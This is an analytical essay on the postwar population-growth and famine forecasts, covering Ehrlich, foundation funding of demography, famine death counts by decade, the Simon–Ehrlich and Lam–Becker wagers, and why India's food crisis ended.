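### One simulation behind several reports

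The belief that population growth was keeping poor countries poor is easier to trace. Merchant (2021), in *American Demographers and Global Population Policy in the Postwar World*, reconstructs much of its history from archives and interviews.

Moore had made his fortune by inventing the Dixie Cup, a disposable paper cup. In 1954 he and two other businessmen published "The Population Bomb." It warned that population growth abroad would lead to poverty, communist revolution and finally nuclear war. The pamphlet convinced Eugene Black, the president of the World Bank, that loans to fast-growing countries would be wasted. Because it appealed to American interests, Black asked the demographer Frank Notestein for a pamphlet he could send to those countries, arguing that slower growth would be good for them.

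Notestein replied that he had no empirical evidence that rapid population growth prevented economic development. Black then arranged a World Bank grant for Notestein's office at Princeton to produce some. The grant led to Coale and Hoover's 1958 study of India, the simulation whose assumptions determined its result.

Moore brought the study to the attention of General William Draper, who was leading a review of American military aid. In 1959 Draper's committee recommended helping poor countries lower their birth rates. George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's former science adviser, then organized the National Academy of Sciences' study of population. According to Merchant, he decided in advance that it would endorse Draper's recommendation, and his panel did little more than repeat Coale and Hoover. Moore and Draper later bought full-page newspaper advertisements publicizing both the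 Princeton study and the Academy's report.

Someone who had heard of the study, the committee and the report might have counted three expert judgments. Suppose an independent judgment is right two times in three. If all three were independent and agreed, they would raise even odds to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If two of them only repeated the first, the odds would be 2 to 1, or 67%.

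This is the strongest evidence that people counted one analysis several times. It is weaker evidence that demographers were herding, because Notestein refused to claim what he could not support. Coale and Hoover also published their assumptions, which economists and demographers in Latin America examined in the late 1960s before rejecting the conclusion.

The study was also about incomes rather than famine. Coale's panel at the Academy relied on it and still thought India's output could probably keep ahead of its population growth for a generation. So skeptics cannot use this episode to show that the famine forecast spread by herding.

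### What the foundations paid for

American foundations paid for much of the growth of demography after the Second World War. The most important were the Rockefeller Foundation, the Ford Foundation and the Population Council, which John D. Rockefeller 3rd and Notestein founded in 1952. The Council got most of its money from Rockefeller sources at first and later from Ford.

| Funder | What it paid for |
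|---|---|
| Rockefeller Foundation | Population research at Princeton from 1944, and later the Population Council |
| Population Council | A new intrauterine device, fellowships, surveys abroad, UN training centers in India, Chile and Egypt, and the Academy's 1963 study |
| Ford Foundation | Population centers at four American universities, an institute in the Philippines, and much of the Population Council's later budget |

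The money may have influenced what demographers concluded. Notestein and his Princeton colleague Kingsley Davis at first blamed colonial rule for keeping poor countries poor. Soon after the Rockefeller Foundation made its first grant to Princeton in 1944, Notestein dropped colonial rule from his explanation and began to treat population growth itself as the obstacle. Merchant thinks this was probably a response to skeptical social scientists at the foundation. Davis took up the idea of natural limits in 1948, the year he began accepting money from Fairfield Osborn's Conservation Foundation.

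Events could also have changed their minds. According to *The Population Bomb*, the death rate in Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) fell from 22 per thousand people in 1945 to 10 in 1954, after a campaign against malaria with the insecticide DDT. Anyone who saw deaths fall that fast had good reason to worry more about population growth. This might explain why Davis changed his view in 1948, but Notestein began to change his before the campaign started in 1946. In Notestein's case, the timing favors Merchant's explanation but cannot prove it.

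The Population Council also helped create evidence for its own policy. By 1970 researchers had completed about 400 surveys of contraceptive knowledge, attitudes and practice in at least fifty countries. Interviewers told women that some couples do something to avoid having too many children, and asked whether they approved. Some women gave the answer they thought the interviewer wanted, and others lied or made fun of the questions. The analysts coded the replies into standard categories, which hid these problems. The Council then used the results to convince governments that people wanted family planning. Merchant thinks real demand was probably higher than the Council had expected but almost certainly lower than the surveys suggested.

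Some agreement between governments was also less independent than it looked. In 1966 twelve heads of state signed a resolution calling access to family planning a human right. The Council's communications director had drafted it, and the leaders signed at Rockefeller's request.

The Philippines adopted a population policy in 1971 on the advice of a committee led by the demographer Mercedes Concepcion. She had studied in Chicago on a Population Council fellowship and directed the institute that the Ford Foundation had paid for. Merchant writes that anyone could have predicted the committee's conclusion. But Concepcion may well have reached it from the evidence, since the figures Ehrlich quoted showed the Philippine population doubling every 20 years.

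A comparison with French-speaking countries helps separate the effect of funding from the effect of the evidence. These countries mostly stayed out of the Council's programs, and their demographers usually trained in France, where the tradition favored larger families. These demographers generally rejected American ideas about population growth and development, although they had access to the same world population figures. The American conclusion therefore did not follow from the evidence alone. But the French-trained demographers had also learned from teachers within a tradition, so their disagreement does not show that they judged the evidence independently.

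The foundations probably had more influence on what demographers recommended than on what they measured. Merchant stresses how incomplete population data still were in the 1950s and 1960s, but later figures confirm that the world's population was growing by about 2% a year. Besides paying for work on birth control, the Rockefeller and Ford foundations supported the research that produced high-yielding wheat and rice.

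### The publicity campaign

According to a note at the front of *The Population Bomb*, Moore's fund distributed more than two million copies of his pamphlet. In January 1968 the Campaign to Check the Population Explosion began running full-page advertisements in The New York Times and The Washington Post. One showed a stopwatch and claimed that someone died of starvation every 8.6 seconds. That comes to about 3.7 million deaths a year, close to the 3.5 million that Ehrlich quoted, so both figures may come from the same estimate.

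Some of the publicity went further than the estimates. The cover of a 1970 printing of Ehrlich's book has the line "While you are reading these words four people will have died from starvation." At 3.5 million deaths a year, four people would die about every 36 seconds, which is much longer than it takes to read the line.

The Sierra Club, an American conservation group, also helped spread the warning. The club's *Paul R. Ehrlich Was Much Maligned* (2026) reports that it encouraged Ehrlich to write the book. David Brower, its executive director, wanted it quickly because he hoped to influence the 1968 presidential election. The Ehrlichs wrote a first draft in about three weeks from Paul's lecture notes.

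Brower's foreword contains some of the best evidence of social pressure among conservationists. He recalls that people complained in the 1950s when he mentioned population in his speeches, and that within a few years they complained more loudly if he forgot to. He credits the zoologist Raymond Cowles, who spoke at a Sierra Club conference, with changing the club's view. His account fits conformity or a cascade, but an audience that found Cowles's evidence convincing would have behaved the same way.

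According to Smithsonian magazine, no major newspaper reviewed the book for the first four months, and The New York Times gave it a single paragraph almost a year after it came out. But by late 1969 it was selling well, and the publisher was reprinting it every month.

Ehrlich first appeared on The Tonight Show in February 1970, and thousands of viewers wrote in. Its host, Johnny Carson, usually avoided professors because he expected them to be dull, but Ehrlich was funny and blunt. Carson had him back for more than an hour in April, just before the first Earth Day, and Ehrlich became a regular guest. By 1971 his book had sold more than two million copies, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*.

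These appearances explain how millions of Americans heard the forecast, and Carson had no reason to check it against harvest figures before inviting Ehrlich back. But they don't explain the experts' conclusions, which were published before Ehrlich was famous. The Academy's report came out in 1963, and the Paddocks' book and the study for Johnson came out in 1967.

The campaign probably had more effect on Congress. The government's aid agency increased its spending on population programs from $10 million in 1965 to nearly $125 million in 1972, and Merchant gives Moore and Draper most of the credit. But India's harvest failed twice in those years, which gave Congress a reason to act apart from the advertising.

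### What dissent cost

People who doubted the warnings could expect ridicule. In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich mocked "professional optimists" who announced the end of the population explosion whenever birth rates dipped. He compared them to someone who sees the temperature rise from five below zero to three below in December and concludes that spring is coming. He named no one, but Donald Bogue had published "The End of the Population Explosion" the year before.

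Ehrlich was harsher about the economist Julian Simon. Bauch recounts in *The Bomb That Never Went Off* that Ehrlich compared Simon to a flat-earther and said Simon's views were as useful as astrology is to a nuclear physicist.

Critics were ridiculed but still got published. In his 1970 article "The Nonsense Explosion," which the Los Angeles Times column mentions, Ben Wattenberg pointed out that American birth rates were already falling. The New Republic published it, though the magazine had said in 1965 that the famine had started. Among the other critics, Simon taught at the University of Maryland, and Kuznets and Schultz were leading economists.

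Demographers who doubted Ehrlich had research money to lose, and most of them kept quiet in public. Their silence is good evidence of conformity, but their private doubts count against a cascade, in which they would have deferred to Ehrlich's judgment.

Pressure sometimes worked against the warnings too. When Draper's committee reported in 1959, the Catholic bishops of the United States announced that they would oppose any government program to promote birth control. Eisenhower rejected the committee's recommendation, even though he may have shared its worries. People who called for government birth control programs in the 1950s were taking a political risk, which people who are just following a crowd don't usually do.

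### Whether believers changed their minds

Harvests improved from 1968, and farmers in Asia quickly adopted the new wheat and rice. This news should have ended a cascade of belief in the famine forecast, but it should also have made people who had judged the food figures for themselves more hopeful. So if believers changed their minds, that would not show whether they had followed each other or responded to the same evidence. If they refused to change, that would count against both explanations.

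Ehrlich reported in *The Population Bomb* that the good harvest of 1967 had already moved some agricultural specialists, especially at the US Department of Agriculture, from pessimism to "limited optimism."

Lester Brown, an economist who had worked at the department, warned of serious food shortages in the mid-1960s but took a hopeful view of the new grains in *Seeds of Change* (1970). He warned of scarcity again in *By Bread Alone* (1974), after bad harvests in 1972 and a sharp rise in grain prices. Brown may have given too much weight to the latest news, but he was plainly paying attention to harvests.

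When Norman Borlaug, who bred the new wheat, accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he said that the Green Revolution had given humanity "a breathing space." He said it could provide enough food for three decades if governments carried it out fully, but that only lower birth rates would make the success last. Borlaug knew the evidence on yields as well as anyone and could judge it without relying on other people's opinions. His speech shows that a well-informed person could reject Ehrlich's forecast for the 1970s and still fear population growth.

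Ehrlich himself changed his position very little. He attributed the recovery of 1967 largely to good weather, although he had treated the droughts of 1965 and 1966 as signs of an approaching crisis. In 1971 he added the 1980s to the period in which he predicted famines. In *The End of Affluence* (1974), he and his wife wrote that a billion or more people could starve. In *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) called the basic message of *The Population Bomb* even more important than when they wrote the book.

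Someone who had joined a cascade on thin evidence should have been easier to persuade than Ehrlich was. He behaved like a person with a firm theory and a public reputation to protect, and he could have had both without following anyone else.

The Academy's view that population growth slowed development outlasted the famine scare, but good harvests were never a direct test of it. The Academy's research arm softened its conclusions only in 1986, but it did so because evidence on saving had undercut Coale and Hoover's assumption.

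### Officials, demographers and biologists

The case for herding is strongest for officials and politicians. Few of them could judge a simulation of the Indian economy, so they had to rely on endorsements, several of which repeated one study. But many also had reasons to want the conclusion. Black was looking for support for a view he already held, and Kistiakowsky had chosen his answer before the panel met. President Kennedy, who offered help with family planning after the Academy's report, was eager to show his independence from the Vatican. Herding helps explain how the belief spread through Washington, but motives like these may explain just as much.

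Demographers had good evidence for rapid population growth and did not need to copy anyone to believe in it. Their agreement that governments should promote family planning is more doubtful, because the same few funders paid for their training and research, and most of those who disliked the popular warnings kept quiet. Skeptics have good grounds to discount that agreement because of shared funding and conformity, but not because of a cascade.

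The common-evidence explanation fits food specialists best. They worked from the same harvest figures, reached somewhat different conclusions, and in some cases changed their minds when harvests changed.

Biologists are the hardest group to judge. Ehrlich and others had read Vogt and Osborn. These biologists had learned little about Indian farming from their own research, so they depended on other people for facts about food. But they knew from their own field that animal populations can outgrow their food and crash, which could have led many of them to the same conclusion independently.

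Noah Smith, in *Why Paul Ehrlich got everything wrong*, thinks the unrest of the late 1960s made people, including scientists, feel that change was running out of control. That shared mood could have led people to agree without having evidence or copying each other. But Vogt wrote in 1948 and Bowles spoke in 1965, so the mood better explains why the warnings became popular than where they came from.

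When critics mocked the television program 60 Minutes for interviewing Ehrlich about wildlife, Ehrlich replied that *The Population Bomb* had been peer-reviewed. Smith answers that a mistake endorsed by a whole community of experts is "much worse" than one made by "a lone kook." He is right that it does more damage, because people who cannot check a claim themselves rely on experts to catch one another's mistakes, and if a whole field makes the same mistake, nobody is left to catch it.

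But a few reviewers do not necessarily represent a whole field, and many demographers disliked the book. Smith's criticism applies fully only if most relevant scientists accepted the forecast of mass famine. Their published work cannot settle this, because a footnote shows which figures an author cited, but not whether those figures or a colleague's opinion persuaded the author. A confidential poll of biologists and agronomists in 1968 might have settled it, but no such poll appears in the histories of the episode.

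## How the predictions turned out

The skeptics' second premise is that the experts were wrong. Records of deaths and food supplies can show whether this is true of the famine forecasts, even though researchers dispute the death toll of almost every large famine. *The Limits to Growth* forecast that growth would reach its limits by 2072, so the forecasts that can be judged now are mainly those of Ehrlich and the Paddocks.

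### Famine deaths by decade

Demographers measure a famine by its excess deaths, meaning deaths from starvation or disease beyond those that would have happened anyway. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) gives low and high estimates of the deaths in famines since the mid-nineteenth century that killed at least a thousand people. The totals below add up these estimates by decade, dividing the deaths from any famine that spanned more than one decade according to the number of years in each.

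| Period | Deaths, middle estimate | Low to high |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s, China | 16 million | 10 to 22 million |
| 1960s, rest of the world | 0.6 million | 0.4 to 0.9 million |
| 1970s | 3.4 million | 2.2 to 4.6 million |
| 1980s | 1.3 million | 1.1 to 1.6 million |
| 1990s | 1.5 million | 0.7 to 2.3 million |
| 2000s | 2.8 million | 1.0 to 4.6 million |
| 2010 to 2016 | 0.3 million | 0.3 million |

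China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 15 and 33 million people, and the middle estimate is more than double that for any other famine on the list. It followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to transform Chinese farming and industry within a few years. The Chinese authorities insisted at the time that they had averted famine, and some Western observers agreed. Demographers could not estimate the deaths properly until China released population data in the early 1980s. The worst famine on record had ended seven years before *The Population Bomb* came out, but Ehrlich could not have known how bad it was.

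Outside China, famine deaths rose more than fivefold from the 1960s to the 1970s. Including China hides this rise and makes famine appear to collapse just after the warnings. The rise contradicts critics who say famine simply declined after 1968, but it may be overstated because deaths in India in the 1960s may be undercounted. One disaster database lists 1.5 million deaths from drought in India in 1965, which Our World in Data leaves out because it found nothing to corroborate the figure. Official statistics show very few excess deaths in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966 and 1967, but demographers who checked them thought the records were too poor to rule out more.

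Ehrlich's forecast was wrong by far more than errors in the records could explain. He predicted "hundreds of millions" of deaths, which means at least 200 million, or about 60 times the middle estimate for the 1970s. His revised edition extended the forecast to include the 1980s, but even the highest estimates for every famine in both decades total 6.2 million deaths, or 3% of 200 million.

Famine deaths also fell steeply over the longer record. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* counts about 130 million deaths in great famines (those that killed at least 100,000 people) between 1870 and 1970, and fewer than 9 million from 1970 to 2022. Great famines have become only slightly rarer, with about five beginning in each decade before 1950 and about four in each decade since, but the later ones killed far fewer people.

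The decline in famine deaths has stalled recently. Human Progress' *famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past* quotes a count of more than a million famine deaths from 2020 to 2023, about as many as in some whole decades since the 1970s. The figures are rough. Our World in Data's *Deaths from famines by region and decade* (2025) repeats the World Peace Foundation's warning that its own list is better suited to general conclusions than to precise statistics. For example, estimates of excess deaths in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 1998 and 2007 range from under 0.9 million to 5.4 million, largely because researchers disagree about how many people would have died without the war.

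### The famines that did occur

Ehrlich and the Paddocks forecast that people would starve because there was too little food for their growing numbers, so a famine fits their forecasts poorly if people starved because of a war or because they could not afford the available food.

| Famine | Estimated deaths | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Biafra (Nigeria), 1968–70 | 500,000 to 1 million | Civil war and blockade |
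| Sahel (West Africa), 1969–74 | 0 to 101,000 | Drought |
| Ethiopia, 1972–75 | 200,000 to 500,000 | Drought, poverty and official neglect |
| Bangladesh, 1974 | 500,000 to 1.5 million | Floods and soaring food prices |
| Cambodia, 1979 | 1.2 to 2 million | Khmer Rouge rule and war |
| Ethiopia, 1983–85 | 590,000 to 1 million | Drought and civil war |

Cambodia and Biafra account for more than half the famine deaths of the 1970s, and neither famine was a case of population outgrowing the land. The famine in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, fits the predictions better. People there depended on rain-fed crops and herds, their numbers were growing fast, and the rains failed for several years. But it was one of the smallest famines of the decade, and the lowest estimate of its excess deaths is zero.

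Ethiopia's famines also began with drought, but the government made both worse. In the early 1970s the emperor's officials played down the hunger in the northern provinces. A decade later the government was fighting rebels in the north, and the war kept relief from many people who needed it.

The 1974 famine in Bangladesh is the hardest case for Ehrlich's critics, because the country was very poor and crowded and its population was growing quickly. Yet neither food production nor food per person fell significantly that year. The economist Martin Ravallion argued that the floods led people to expect a shortage, so they hoarded rice, and the price rose beyond what many families could pay. Other researchers think speculators were betting that the government could no longer hold prices down.

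A neo-Malthusian can plausibly reply that population growth contributed to the 1974 famine by leaving many Bangladeshi families with little or no land, so a jump in the price of rice could kill them. If so, the danger should have grown with the population. But Bangladesh now has more than twice as many people as in 1974, and Our World in Data lists no famine there since.

India had one disputed case of famine, during a drought in the state of Maharashtra in 1972 and 1973. A public works program employed as many as five million people so that they could buy food. The economist Jean Drèze concluded that the program averted famine, but the demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna estimated 130,000 excess deaths after correcting for unregistered deaths.

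The Paddocks predicted the timing of famine more accurately than Ehrlich predicted its scale. They expected famine in 1975, and famines struck Ethiopia, Bangladesh, Somalia and the Sahel between 1972 and 1975. They were much worse at predicting which countries would suffer. They judged India and Egypt beyond saving, but neither had the famine they expected. They thought American food could save Pakistan, which in 1967 still included what is now Bangladesh. Under their plan, the United States would have cut off food aid to India partly so that it could help Pakistan. India then avoided mass famine, while the former eastern half of Pakistan did not.

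### The death rate and chronic hunger

Famine death tolls leave out people who die of chronic hunger. Many observers called Niger's 2005 food crisis a famine, but it caused almost no excess deaths because the usual death rate there was already so high. A defender of Ehrlich could argue that the famine totals omit most of the people he had in mind.

Ehrlich predicted a great increase in deaths from hunger, so the test is whether deaths rose. The broadest counts give enormous totals, but counted this way, hunger was already killing people on a similar scale before 1968. At the 3.5 million deaths a year that Ehrlich quoted in 1968, hunger would kill 200 million people in 57 years. At ten million a year, a figure that might include every child whose death malnutrition helped to cause, it would kill that many in 20 years.

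The world's death rate provides that test without anyone having to decide which deaths count as starvation. An extra 200 million deaths over ten years is 20 million a year. In a world of four billion people, that would add

20 million / 4,000 million = 5 deaths per 1,000 people a year

to a death rate of about 12 per 1,000, unless deaths from other causes fell just as fast. UN estimates instead show the rate falling to about 10 by 1980 and below 8 by 2019. The Covid-19 pandemic pushed it up to nearly 9 in 2021, and it has since dropped back below 8. For starvation on Ehrlich's scale to hide inside those figures, deaths from everything else would have had to fall by roughly half almost at once.

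The death rate may rise in the coming decades even if nobody goes hungry, because the world's population is aging and old people die at higher rates. So an increase would not by itself show that Ehrlich was right but early.

The food supply grew faster than the population. According to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the world's supply rose from about 2,200 calories per person per day in the early 1960s to nearly 3,000 in the early 2020s. These figures are averages, so they don't show who got the food, and they include food that people later threw away.

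The FAO's estimates of undernourishment come closer to that. Around 1970, about 900 million people in developing countries, or roughly a third of their population, did not get enough calories. In 2024 the figure was about 670 million people, or 8% of the world's population. The FAO has changed its methods several times, so the comparison is approximate. The share of people who go hungry has clearly fallen far, but the number has fallen by only about a quarter in half a century, and that number was higher in 2024 than in 2014.

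Deaths attributed directly to hunger have become much rarer. Noah Smith's *Why Paul Ehrlich got everything wrong* puts them at about 212,000 in 2019. That count is narrow, since a malnourished child who dies of measles is usually recorded as a measles death.

Countries with more hunger tend to have faster population growth, which fits the neo-Malthusian view, but fast growth did not prevent hunger from falling in the countries with data. Our World in Data compared countries' population growth over about 25 years with their scores on the Global Hunger Index, which combines undernourishment, underweight and stunted children, and child deaths. Hunger fell in every country with scores for the start and end of the period except Iraq, and it fell most where the population grew fastest. Those countries started out hungrier, so they had more room to improve. The comparison also leaves out Somalia,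 South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which lack data and where the results might have been worse.

### Lam's fifty-year review

David Lam, an economist at the University of Michigan, reviewed the whole period in his 2011 presidential address to the Population Association of America. The world had added four billion people in about fifty years, but Lam found that food production had grown faster than population in every decade since the 1960s. Poverty had declined in much of the developing world, and more children were going to school. The prices of most natural resources had fallen for much of the period. He thought Africa had done less well than Asia and Latin America.

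Lam's record is strong evidence against the claim, made in 1968, that the world could not feed billions more people. It is much weaker evidence against the belief, more common among demographers, that slower population growth would help poor countries. Incomes might have risen even faster with fewer births, which a record of what happened cannot rule out. The skeptics' second premise is therefore true of the famine forecast but unsettled for the economic claim.

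Lam also pointed out that food prices had risen sharply after 2000. He expected them to fall again, and he challenged anyone in the audience who disagreed to a bet. He was following the example of Julian Simon, who had beaten Ehrlich in the best-known wager in this dispute.

### The bet between Simon and Ehrlich

Ehrlich had supposedly offered even money that England would not exist in 2000, and in 1980 Simon wrote in Social Science Quarterly that he would take the bet. He also offered a more realistic bet of $10,000 that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run. Ehrlich could choose the materials and any date more than a year away.

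Ehrlich and his colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each at the prices of September 29, 1980. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjustment for inflation, Simon would pay the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay. The terms slightly favored Ehrlich, since he could lose no more than $1,000 and Simon's loss had no limit.

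The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, the largest increase in any decade up to then. All five metals became cheaper after adjustment for inflation. Chromium fell only from $3.90 to $3.70 a pound, but general prices rose by more than half, so its real price fell by about 40%. Tin fell from $8.72 to $3.88 a pound, a real fall of about 70%. In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07, the difference between the basket's original price of $1,000 and its new price of $423.93 in 1980 dollars.

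Simon was also lucky. Michael Fumento, one of Ehrlich's harshest critics, concedes in RealClearMarkets' *Paul Ehrlich Wasn't Premature* (2026) that commodity prices peaked in 1980 after a great rise, and that Ehrlich would have done much better with a bet from 1970 to 1980. In 2010 the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski calculated that if the same bet had been made in other periods between 1900 and 2008, Simon would have won only 38.4% of the time. The investor Jeremy Grantham found that Simon would have lost on four of the five metals if the bet had run until 2011.

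These results also need care, because they depend a good deal on the choice of metals and dates. Ten-year periods that start a year apart share nine years of prices, so a single boom can make Ehrlich the winner in several consecutive periods. The economist Mark Perry found that the real price of a broader commodity index fell significantly from 1934 to 2013.

The bet measured the real price of five metals over ten years. Recessions, new mines and exchange rates all affect that price, and any of them can outweigh population growth for a decade. Simon's win therefore shows that a growing population need not make metals scarcer within ten years. It provides very little evidence about whether they will eventually become scarce, and none about famine. Ehrlich later wrote that he had thought renewable resources mattered more than metals but accepted the bet anyway.

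He and the climatologist Stephen Schneider then offered Simon a second wager on 15 trends, with $1,000 on each. They bet, for example, that by 2004 the world would be warmer, with less cropland per person, less rice and wheat grown per person, and fewer species. Simon refused. He compared the offer to answering his prediction of better performances at the next Olympics with a bet on the condition of the track. The anti-Malthusian Pierre Desrochers and two colleagues later worked out that Simon would have lost 11 of the 15.

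Simon had a point about some of these trends. If yields rise, the world needs less cropland per person, so a decline can be a sign of success. But most people would consider a warming climate or the loss of species harmful, and Simon declined to bet on those too, so the two men disagreed about what to measure as much as about what would happen.

### The bet between Becker and Lam

Stan Becker, a demographer at Johns Hopkins University, accepted Lam's challenge in 2011. He believed that shortages of fresh water, oil and farmland would push food prices up. Becker and Lam describe the result in *A Wager on Global Food Prices 2001–2020* (2021).

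Lam and Becker bet $200 on each of the five groups in the FAO's inflation-adjusted price index for internationally traded food: cereals, meat, dairy, oils and sugar. They agreed to compare the average price for 2011 to 2020 with the average for 2001 to 2010. The later average was about 19% higher, and all five groups had become more expensive, so Lam owed Becker $194.

Lam, the optimist, lost even though prices fell in almost every year after his address, because the bet compared average prices over two decades. For example, an index that climbs steadily from 60 to 120 over one decade and then falls steadily to 94 over the next averages 90 in the first decade and 107 in the second. The second average is 19% higher, although prices fell throughout that decade.

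Lam was right about production, which kept growing faster than population in every region, including sub-Saharan Africa. Becker accepts that food per person increased and that this leaves the link between population and prices unclear. He attributes part of the pressure on cereals to the growing demand for meat, since farmers feed more of the harvest to animals. He is more worried that farmers are clearing forests and draining underground water that will not soon refill to produce all this food.

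Lam points out that the real price of food in 2020 was close to its price in 1960, when the world had less than half as many people. By this measure, food became no scarcer over those sixty years, but someone who bet against scarcity in the wrong decade could still have lost. The outcome of a ten-year bet on prices depends mostly on when it starts, so calorie intake and death rates are better evidence about Ehrlich's forecast than either wager.

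### Ehrlich's defense of his record

Ehrlich never accepted that events had refuted him. Angry Bear's *Paul Ehrlich and me* (2026) quotes an account of his later years in which he was still predicting, in 2008, "an unhappy increase in the death rate." The rate kept falling for another decade. In 2023 he appealed to peer review and said that if he was always wrong, so was science.

In a 2018 interview quoted by the free-market blog MasterResource, Ehrlich admitted that many of the details and timings in *The Population Bomb* had been wrong, but he maintained that the book was right overall. He called the collapse of civilization "a near certainty" within the next few decades unless people stopped destroying the natural world. He thought the best size for the human population was under two billion.

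The details and timing are most of the content of a famine forecast. Ehrlich's claim was worth checking because it gave a number of deaths and a decade. Once he gave those up, he was left with the claim that a population cannot grow forever on a finite planet, which no harvest in the 1970s could have disproved.

His later warnings were about consumption and damage to nature. In 2022 he told 60 Minutes that "humanity is not sustainable," according to the Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich’s Population Bomb*. He estimated that giving everyone an American standard of living would take five more Earths. Figures for calories and famine deaths cannot refute that claim. The NESS, a blog by scientific skeptics, says that Ehrlich's past errors do not make him wrong now but are a reason to check whether he was still relying on the same false premises. That seems the right way to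 treat a forecaster with a bad record.

### The dispute over his obituaries

When Ehrlich died in March 2026, the New York Times wrote in the subheading of its obituary that he had faced criticism "when his predictions proved premature." The word "premature" annoyed his critics. A Los Angeles Times columnist asked which predictions had been premature, since England still existed, famine had become rare and Americans were living longer than ever.

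"Premature" implies that the prediction will come true later, or at least that events are moving toward it. In the half century after 1968, neither the death rate nor food per person was moving toward mass famine, so the word is misleading about the forecast that made Ehrlich famous. It might suit some of his warnings about the loss of species, but the Times applied it to a book that, according to the same subheading, "forecast global famines."

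Stanford University's obituary, *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died*, quotes Chris Field, a colleague who credits Ehrlich's "pioneering vision" with creating sustainability science. The geographer Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, calls him one of the most influential scientists of the twentieth century but says his overemphasis on population influenced oppressive policies. Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, notes that Ehrlich published more than 1,100 scientific articles.

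The dispute resumed on November 18, when the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, a leading scientific journal, published a tribute to Paul Ehrlich. The conservative site Townhall attacked the tribute on December 1. Two days later the journalist Jerusalem Demsas also attacked it in The Argument, a liberal magazine, under the headline *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*.

Demsas grants that a eulogy may leave things out, but she objects that the tribute calls Ehrlich a "visionary" without explaining his vision, which included support for coercive sterilization in India. By her account, it has one paragraph on *The Population Bomb* and puts "failed predictions" in quotation marks, as if only his critics thought they had failed. She contrasts Ehrlich with other scientists PNAS has honored in the same series, such as Stephen Hawking, who predicted in 1971 what would happen when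 two black holes merge. Physicists confirmed his prediction in 2025. She also credits Ehrlich with being specific enough for others to check his work.

Scientists agree that hundreds of millions of people did not starve in the 1970s, but the tribute's quotation marks suggest that they still disagree about it. The tribute's defenders could argue that a scientific journal should remember a biologist mainly for his biology, and Ehrlich's research on how butterflies and plants evolve together does not depend on his famine forecast. But that would be a reason to leave the forecast out or to say plainly that it failed.

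## Why the predicted famines did not come

The food supply outgrew the population after 1968, and there are three possible explanations of why the forecasts of mass famine failed:

1. The forecasters reasoned badly, and mass famine would not have come in the 1970s even without new crops.
2. The danger was real, but better crops that breeders had already developed removed it.
3. The warnings frightened people into preventing the famines, which would make the population alarm a self-defeating forecast.

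Ehrlich and the Paddocks were simply wrong if the first explanation is right, and unlucky if the second is. If the third is right, the world owes them thanks. The familiar account, that the Green Revolution saved the world from famine, is the second explanation. Harvest records and studies estimating what would have happened without the new crops help show how much of the outcome each explanation accounts for.

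### How short wheat and rice raise yields

Traditional wheat is tall and puts much of its growth into stalk and leaves. If a farmer gives it a lot of fertilizer, the heads grow too heavy for the long stems and the plants topple before harvest. Fertilizer was therefore of limited use to most farmers in Asia.

Semi-dwarf varieties have short, stiff stems. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, explain that such plants turn more of their energy into grain and stay upright under heavy doses of fertilizer. Suppose a hectare of tall wheat grows 6 tons of plant, of which a third, or 2 tons, is grain. A short variety that puts half of the same growth into grain yields 3 tons. If fertilizer then raises the total growth to 9 tons, the short variety yields 4.5 tons, while the tall one may fall flat.

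Breeders took more than twenty years to get these plants to farmers in Asia. Most of the dates below come from Gollin and colleagues and from Evenson and Gollin (2001), in *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century*.

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1943 | The Rockefeller Foundation starts the breeding program in Mexico that Norman Borlaug comes to lead |
| 1948 | The program releases its first wheat resistant to rust, a fungus that cuts yields |
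| 1953 | Breeders start crossing in semi-dwarf wheat |
| 1960 | Donors found the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines |
| 1962 | The institute makes the cross that leads to the rice variety IR8 |
| 1963 | Borlaug brings semi-dwarf wheat seed to India |
| 1965 | India and Pakistan release semi-dwarf wheat to farmers |
| 1966 | The institute releases IR8 |
| 1968 | India harvests a record wheat crop, and *The Population Bomb* appears |

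The new institutes worked on a much larger scale than national programs. India's rice program made a few dozen crosses a year around 1960, while the institute in the Philippines averaged more than 2,500 a year in its early years. Nobody owned the new varieties, and farmers could save part of a harvest to plant, sell or give to neighbors. By 1970 farmers in India, Pakistan, Nepal and what is now Bangladesh had planted nearly 10 million hectares of the new wheat. By 1978 they had doubled that area, to about two-thirds of their wheat land.

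Even the name "Green Revolution" predates Ehrlich's book by two months. William Gaud, the head of the American government's aid agency, coined it in a speech in Washington in March 1968. *The Rise and Demise of Integrated Pest Management in Rice in Indonesia* quotes him contrasting the Green Revolution with the "violent Red Revolution" of the Soviets.

### What ended India's food crisis

India was the main example in the famine forecasts, so its harvests are the best evidence for comparing the first two explanations. These are the government's figures, in millions of tons.

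| Harvest year | All grain | Wheat | Other grain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964–65 | 89.4 | 12.3 | 77.1 |
| 1965–66 (drought) | 72.3 | 10.4 | 61.9 |
| 1966–67 (drought) | 74.2 | 11.4 | 62.8 |
| 1967–68 | 95.1 | 16.5 | 78.5 |
| 1968–69 | 94.0 | 18.7 | 75.4 |
| 1969–70 | 99.5 | 20.1 | 79.4 |
| 1970–71 | 108.4 | 23.8 | 84.6 |

India's 1967–68 harvest was 21 million tons larger than the previous year's, and wheat accounted for only 5 million tons of the increase. If the wheat crop had only matched its old record of 12.3 million tons, the total harvest would have been about 91 million tons, still a record for India. The emergency therefore ended mainly because the rains returned, though the new seeds helped.

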